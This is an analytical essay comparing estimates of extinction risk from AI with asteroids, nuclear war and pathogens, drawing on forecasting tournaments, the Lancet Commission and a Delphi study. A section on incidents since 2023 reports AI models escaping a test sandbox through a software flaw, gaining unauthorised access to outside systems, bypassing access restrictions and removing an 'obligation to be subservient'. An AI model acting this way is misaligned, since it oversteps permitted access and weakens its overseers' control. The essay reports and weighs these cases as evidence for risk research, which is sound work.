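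A probability of catastrophe is harder to interpret for AI than for asteroids. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes that an asteroid forecast can leave out human action. Scientists estimate how often asteroids arrive, and governments then decide whether to try to deflect one. Climate forecasters can likewise describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the sake of the climate. But nobody can describe AI development without any safety effort, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. When one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent, they may be assuming different amounts of effort to prevent it.

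The commenter's conclusion that probabilities are useless here seems too strong. A forecaster can state the condition a probability depends on, such as "if safety spending stays at its present share of AI budgets". Forecasts of nuclear war have the same problem, since the risk depends on what diplomats do next year.

Alien invasion is the extreme case. It has no past frequencies, no tested model and no observed precursors, since nobody has ever found any sign of aliens. The only support for it is an argument, roughly that the universe contains a great many planets, intelligent life might have arisen on some of them, and it might be hostile and able to get here. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years. Presumably readers would ask for the evidence and ignore the number if there was none.

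In 2024, much of the case for an AI catastrophe also consisted of argument. But AI systems existed, so people could run experiments on them, which they cannot do with aliens.

### The argument against putting a number on it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government, unlike someone offering odds on the Kentucky Derby, owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do because of a probability. They say a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own use.

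A forecaster could justify a probability by induction from a reference class of similar past cases. For car accidents, the choice of class might change an insurer's estimate by only 20 per cent, but a suitable class is harder to find for political events. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

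A forecaster could also reason deductively from a model of how the world works. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust contains it. The asteroid estimate is partly deductive too. For AI, researchers have tried to predict when machines will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs and assuming that a machine would need about as much. Even if that assumption is right, the prediction doesn't cover whether people could control such machines.

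That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that in one large forecasting tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one from the superforecasters, who were selected for their unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The participants' written reasons didn't come from quantitative models. They included the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, and the idea that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it gives forecasters any special authority.

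People sometimes trust a forecaster with a good track record even when the forecaster can't explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record can justify this trust when the forecast is about extinction. They argue that skill at predicting elections doesn't make someone credible on alien landings, because the subjects are too different. They also argue that an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks.

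They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about two sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 per cent, so G gives 1 per cent even to an event whose true probability is one in a million.

F is a better forecaster than G, but their forecasts differ only on the 1 per cent of events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. F's average advantage is roughly 0.01 squared, or one in ten thousand, and chance causes much larger differences in scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G. Under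 the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, F would need on the order of a trillion.

Those enormous numbers are needed only if F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical wherever they agree, so luck on those questions would cancel out. By a similar calculation, about a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough under logarithmic scoring. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough, which would make the test feasible, though slow.

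But passing the test would not show that F was good at forecasting extinction from AI, because a thousand questions about rare floods and bank failures test a forecaster's judgment only about floods and banks. The objection about reference classes therefore seems stronger than the objection about scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule may also push estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but hardly penalizes a forecaster for overstating a tiny risk.

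The rule also rewards people for reporting the average of their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the true risk is one in a million, and a 40 per cent chance that it is one in ten. Her average is about 4 per cent, although she finds one in a million most plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the median, here one in a million, may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a belief. But it would be a mistake to call her 4 per cent inflated. Anyone calculating expected losses needs the average, because it includes the 40 per cent chance she gives to a very serious danger.

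### Replies

Forecasters who defend explicit probabilities answer that people make estimates anyway, just in vaguer words. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast, but one listener may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor use numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent, they responded that this was about a thousand times too high to call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015 per cent.

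Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes as news comes in. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. During the same weeks, newspapers ran confident articles on both sides. The comparison with AI is limited, because there have been many invasions and this question had an answer within three months. Still, people can ask someone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe what would change it. If she says that a day-long AI-enabled attack on the power grid would raise her figure from one in a million to one in a thousand, others learn something about her reasons.

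Weak evidence for a large risk may matter more than good evidence for a small one. Scientists can defend an estimate of one in 100,000 per century for a giant asteroid strike. If the chance of an AI catastrophe might be one in a hundred, AI could deserve more attention, even though its estimate is far shakier. This holds only if the AI estimate stays fairly large after a discount for its weak support. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody knows how much to discount it.

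Another commenter on the essay questions how Narayanan and Kapoor can claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the chance of extinction from AI if nobody can estimate that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

They anticipate part of this in a footnote. They argue there that people who want to restrict others' freedom because the estimates are high must justify those estimates, and that reasons to think the estimates too low are outside the essay's scope. This is a reasonable view about who has to persuade whom before a government acts, but thin evidence is no reason to prefer a low estimate to a high one.

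### What people have observed since 2023

The usual argument that losing control of AI would lead to catastrophe is that AI systems will become far more capable, some will act in ways nobody intended, people will fail to notice or stop them in time, and the result will kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. In early 2023, most of these steps were supported only by argument, though older systems had already found odd ways to satisfy their instructions.

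The evidence of fast progress is now strong. In 2025, researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and found that the best AI models had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that took a person around 50 minutes. The length of tasks that the best models could complete at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released that November, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year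 as in the previous two.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other laboratories gives 1.4. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, but all of these estimates are above one.

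For the argument about catastrophe, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as the speed, because people who worry about losing control have long predicted that AI would help to build better AI, which would then help even more. METR now tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it confidently rules out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

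Outsiders can't check all of this evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Even so, the prediction that AI would speed up AI research rested mostly on argument in 2023, and there are now measurements that support it.

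The evidence for unintended behaviour comes largely from AI companies themselves. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

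Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the original search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing as serious. Four in 481 million isn't a base rate, because about 98 per cent of the transcripts were never flagged and all four incidents happened in tests from a single outside partner.

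In those tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open. Claude was also running without the usual safeguards against hacking. An attack that was meant to stay inside an exercise but reached real targets is closer to an accident than to a rebellion. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its models broke through the barrier meant to contain them.

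Other incidents didn't need an open connection or a hacking test. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

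OpenAI has published its own series of incident reports. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covered the first reports under a new disclosure system, including an incident in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Later that month, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had rated two new incidents critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

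These reports are good evidence that capable systems sometimes do things their developers don't want, and that developers can be slow to find out or to tell anyone. They are weaker evidence that people would fail to stop a dangerous system, since people eventually found these incidents and some companies changed their practices as a result. They don't show that any of the systems wanted to harm anyone. They also concern loss of control, so they add little to the case that someone will deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

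The case that AI could cause human extinction still rests on argument. The harm in these incidents was mostly unauthorised access to computers and data, and nobody has a tested model of how that kind of harm would lead to everyone's death. A nuclear planner can at least calculate from a bomb's yield how much of a city would burn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

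Small AI incidents are a weaker basis for extrapolating to a catastrophe than small asteroid impacts are. Asteroid researchers have records of many sizes of impact, from a process that has barely changed since long before there were people. The AI incidents are all small and nearly all from a single year, and the systems involved keep changing. There is also no agreed scale for measuring them, as diameter is for asteroids, so there is nothing to extrapolate along. Even with asteroids, extending the trend from the two smaller sizes gives an estimate for the largest that is wrong by a factor of ten.

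## What have studies found that estimated these dangers side by side?

Nobody can extrapolate from small AI incidents to a catastrophe, so researchers comparing AI with asteroids and nuclear war have mostly asked people to estimate the probability of each danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such subjective probabilities have no proper basis. The estimates can still be informative when the same people assess several dangers, because people who disagree widely about how large the dangers are may agree about which are larger.

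In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI with goals that conflict with ours, 3.3 per cent from engineered pathogens and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. The AI figure covers loss of control but not misuse. He put the chance from all natural events combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 0.01 per cent. His total for all causes was one in six, and AI accounted for more than half of it.

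Ord's numbers are one careful person's judgments. Rose Hadshar, who collected estimates of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Ord's estimate of 10 per cent beside another author's estimate for the same event over the same period. That author, Fodor, put the risk at 0.0005 per cent, which is 20,000 times lower.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It tried to get beyond individual opinions by having a large group debate risk estimates. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. (Hadshar swaps the two numbers, but her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI extinction question.)

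The participants first made forecasts, then discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote up the main arguments on each side. The organisers offered prizes for good written reasons because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because some questions would not be settled until 2100. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate of these predictions scored highest. The hope is that someone who can predict what thoughtful people will conclude has also understood the evidence. But the method may only reward knowing how the other participants think. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters,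 many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

In the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table lists Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' medians.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
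|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural events | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.67% | 1% | 9.05% |

The AI experts were much more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimate was a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, as the tournament defined it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave 6 per cent for extinction and 20 per cent for catastrophe from all causes. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

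The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median estimate for catastrophe suggests that about 2 per cent of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18 per cent of AI catastrophes. These percentages are rough because the two medians may come from different forecasters.

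The teams' written arguments help explain the difference. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. Nuclear weapons and germs do most of their killing in crowded places and would probably miss some of these people. The sceptics said an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Those who gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction replied that it might pursue survivors with weapons nobody has thought of, or make the whole planet uninhabitable while working towards another goal.

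The figures for pathogens deserve less weight than the rest. The Institute's funders worried that a public discussion of engineered germs might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left the pathogen questions out of the main tournament. Most participants answered them once, in a survey afterwards, without the months of debate that the other questions received.

### How far apart the answers were

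Participants disagreed enormously, which the medians alone don't show. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled all their answers and converted them into annual risks. When these are converted back into totals for 2023 to 2100, the middle 90 per cent of answers on AI extinction range from about one in a million to 37 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent. For nuclear war, they range from about seven in a million to 4 per cent, with a median of 0.1 per cent. For natural events other than disease, they range from about one in seven million to 1 per cent, with a median of 0.005 per cent.

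Those figures leave out people who answered exactly zero (7 of 163 for AI and 10 of 161 for nuclear war). Grilo suspects they meant an astronomically small number. At the median, AI ranks above nuclear war, which ranks above natural events. But at the fifth percentile, the most optimistic end, the estimate for nuclear war is about seven times the one for AI.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than who answers it. The Institute also surveyed the public about extinction, and people who answered in odds, such as "one in a million", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A commenter on the Institute's announcement asked whether the experts' high figures for AI might have the same cause. An employee of the Institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, because the experts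 had mostly formed their views beforehand and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still matter, since a factor of 100 would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. Two people's figures for AI may therefore differ partly because one of them is more pessimistic in general. This is a reason to trust a person's ranking of the dangers more than the size of their estimates.

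Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the results soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

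Some participants gave more mundane explanations for the failure to persuade. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex subjects and would have liked to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The format may therefore have contributed to the failure as much as the strength of the arguments did.

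The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that Ord helped to found, and it pays unusual attention to existential risk. Another group of AI researchers might have given a figure well below 3 per cent, or above it.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

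By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The forecasters' clearest failure in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three benchmarks for language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

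There is only weak evidence that the experts' 3 per cent for AI deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean technology. For example, the superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

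The misses on AI are still relevant, because the superforecasters' low estimate depended partly on expecting slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour, or to transform society just as deeply, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied had previously given a median of 0.225 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Their median for human extinction under the new assumption was 1 per cent. The AI experts' median went from 2 to 6 per cent.

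So people who accept that AI is arriving faster than the superforecasters expected have a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure a few times over. But that wouldn't close the gap with the experts, whose median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high afterwards. Most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do, which mathematics contests cannot settle.

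The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society over the previous nine months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates of catastrophe from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, not about extinction.

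The panel gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent. The Institute also calculated AI's share of each person's estimate of total risk. The median expert's share was about 30 per cent with slow progress and about two-thirds with rapid progress.

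These figures are no higher than the 12 per cent that the AI experts gave in 2022, when the organisers specified no rate of progress. This counts against the idea that each advance in AI has raised expert estimates of catastrophe. It doesn't show that anyone has become less worried, because the people on the two panels differ.

The superforecasters' caution also seems to apply mainly to very large disasters, such as human extinction. When the Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70 per cent, the median expert 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

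The 2026 answers also show a problem with putting the dangers in separate rows. Some panellists argued that AI will play a part in almost everything, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. If an AI system helps a terrorist design a germ, one forecaster may count the result under AI, a second under engineered pathogens and a third under both. Forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give different estimates for the same row.

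### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* compared AI with a much wider set of problems. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, led the work for nearly four years. Kanem presented the result in Berlin on 11 October and, Anderson reports, said that two of the 17 threats the commission compared carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century.

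Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists all 17. The two with "extinction potential" are nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to make biological weapons. The other 15 are:

- air pollution, climate change, natural pandemics and antimicrobial resistance
- conventional war, income inequality, low educational attainment and the collapse of international health aid
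- obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, heavy drinking, childhood malnutrition, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing

The Commission compared the threats in disability-adjusted life-years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat it modelled a best and a worst plausible future from 2025 to 2100, and it treated the gap between them as the loss that policy could avoid. The group of 15 includes only threats with a gap of more than a billion life-years, roughly the loss from two COVID-19 pandemics. Obesity, together with poor diet and inactivity, has the largest gap, at 23.1 billion. Adding the gaps together would count some losses twice, since a person may be both obese and a smoker.

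This measure works well for obesity, because both futures it compares resemble the present, but it works badly for extinction. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, quotes the Commission as saying that the toll of nuclear war could be anything from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors. The gap between those outcomes includes almost everybody, but its size doesn't show how likely the worse one is. Comparing extinction with obesity therefore requires multiplying that gap by a probability.

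A rough calculation shows how much the expected loss depends on that probability. If everyone died in 2060, when the Commission expects nearly 9.5 billion people to be alive, and each lost 40 healthy years before 2100, the loss would be 380 billion healthy life-years. Multiplying this by the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI gives an expected loss of about 1.4 billion, while the AI experts' 3 per cent gives about 11 billion. Both figures exceed the Commission's billion-year threshold but are smaller than the 23.1 billion gap for obesity. The comparison slightly understates the relative danger from AI, because the obesity figure is the difference between two extremes, not an expected loss, and the calculation ignores everyone who would have lived after 2100.

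The same calculation supports leaving out asteroids and supervolcanoes. The Commission accepted that they could in theory cause extinction but judged them too unlikely this century. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural events other than disease at 0.0043 per cent, which comes to about 16 million expected healthy life-years, far below a billion.

The Commission's exclusion of mirror life is harder to defend. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise it. The Commission left it out because nobody has made it yet and it is too early to quantify the danger, but it included AI even though nobody has made an AI system that can kill everyone. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged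 current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The Commission also had no past extinctions to use in modelling the risk from AI, and it used forecasters' opinions instead.

Unlike mirror life, AI already exists, is improving quickly and has done things its developers did not intend. Those are reasonable grounds for treating it as the more pressing danger, but they aren't the grounds the Commission gave. The Commission could put a number on AI because the Institute's 2022 tournament asked 169 people about it. The tournament had no separate extinction question on mirror life. A similar tournament on mirror life would produce a median estimate, and that danger would then count as "quantified" even if no one had learned more about the biology.

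The name "malicious AI" can also mislead. It suggests terrorists and hostile governments, but the Commission used it as the heading for the tournament's figures, 0.4 per cent from superforecasters and 3 per cent from AI specialists. Those figures are estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, with or without anyone's malice, and many of the written arguments were about loss of control. According to Cribb, the Commission's own description of the threat includes a "loss of control" to AI with goals of its own. The figures therefore fit the category's contents better than its name, but they don't show how much of the risk comes from misuse.

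Those forecasts were also four years old. The participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time the Commission reported, the Institute had shown that the participants had underestimated AI progress. The Commission acknowledged that its conclusion on the two extinction threats was "tenuous", as Cribb reports. Still, it would have been better to ask a new panel, or at least to give the estimates that assume powerful AI by 2070 alongside the original ones.

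### The Delphi study and individual estimates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compared the dangers of AI with one another. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

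If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If people adopted practical safeguards, the experts still put all 24 risks above 5 per cent and five above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

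The 21.5 per cent chance within five years is nearly twice the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 to a catastrophe by 2100, but Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (as Hurricane Katrina did), or did some comparably grave but intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and extinction would kill 8,000 times as many as the million in the Delphi study.

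Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the tournament's headline figures are medians. In Grilo's analysis of the tournament, the mean annual risk of extinction from AI was about nine times the median.

The Delphi study can't show whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger. Its "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from malicious people, AI with the wrong goals and malfunction. The category for weapons and cyberattacks, which scored almost as high, covers deliberate human use, and an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They also warn that the different kinds of harm on their scale may not be equally bad, and that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

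They write in their introduction that forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated roughly a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that figure was the median for the AI experts alone. The superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants, estimated about an eighth of that.

Some people who work on AI give much higher estimates than any of these panels. As Anderson notes, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent for extinction within a decade is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole century. Their median for extinction by 2050, 14 years after Hubinger's period ends, was 1.1 per cent.

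Scribner's survey of prominent estimates in September 2026 lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent and Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent. Elon Musk has said about 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, 10 to 25 per cent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of these people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and most give no date.

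Hinton gives such probabilities himself, but he told CNN in August that anyone who does so is making a wild guess and reporting a gut feeling. Scribner's list is also a poor sample of AI researchers, because journalists repeat "99.99 per cent" more readily than "I don't know". It does show that people with long experience of AI can reach almost any answer.

### Which rankings hold

The most consistent result is that human-made dangers rank above natural ones. Ord, the superforecasters and the Lancet Commission all put extinction from AI and from nuclear war well above extinction from asteroids or volcanoes. These estimates aren't independent, since the Commission used the tournament's numbers and many of the tournament's experts had links to Ord's movement. But the ranking also has support that doesn't depend on opinion, because people have survived natural dangers for far longer than they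 have lived with nuclear weapons.

Whether AI or nuclear war ranks as the greater danger depends on the date and the death toll. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. The superforecasters also thought AI more likely to cause extinction by 2100, but only five times as likely. For extinction by 2030, they thought nuclear war ten times as likely as AI. They also thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. LeCun and the superforecasters may therefore agree on the order, if by a nuclear holocaust he means a war that leaves survivors.

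Ord and the superforecasters ranked engineered pathogens and nuclear war in opposite orders. Ord thought an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens was 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. Ord counted permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

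The experts and superforecasters agreed more about where to put extra effort. The Institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their medians for extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. The superforecasters changed the order only when they imagined having $50 billion to allocate in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, they gave the largest share of that money to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests the order changed because they thought AI was getting too little of the existing spending.

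## How much should an estimate be discounted when its evidence is thin?

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. If geologists had reached the same figure for supervolcanoes by counting eruptions, most people would trust the geologists' estimate more. Statisticians have a standard way to adjust estimates for this difference in trust, called shrinkage. They move a noisy estimate toward a prior expectation, and move it further the noisier it is.

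The prior expectation, or prior, is what someone would have believed before seeing the estimate. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), an essay by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, illustrates the idea with beer ratings. The website BeerAdvocate in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, then added the real ones. A beer with three real reviews, all five stars, therefore scores 3.97. A beer with 200 real reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70, and most drinkers would probably expect it to rank well above the first.

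Karnofsky was arguing with donors who multiplied a few rough guesses together and gave to the charity with the highest result. Some told him that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because saving everyone is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success is enough. He objected that this method gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement. A person using it would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that donating the $1,000 to medical research might save two lives.

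### Why the largest estimate is usually too large

Comparing many options makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option that looks best among noisy estimates will probably turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. It ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate was favourable.

*Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple case in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. Luke Muehlhauser discusses a case with 30 options in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and there the expected disappointment grows to about 2.

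The highest estimate in a list of dangers can be far too high. Suppose 30 dangers each have a true chance of one in 10,000, and estimates of them are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be near 1 per cent, about a hundred times too high.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. In their 2007 *Correction*, Smith and Winkler redid some figures because of a simulation error, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved apart. A chance overestimate in one list is also a poor explanation for AI's rank, since Ord and both groups at the tournament ranked it first among extinction risks, though their estimates weren't independent.

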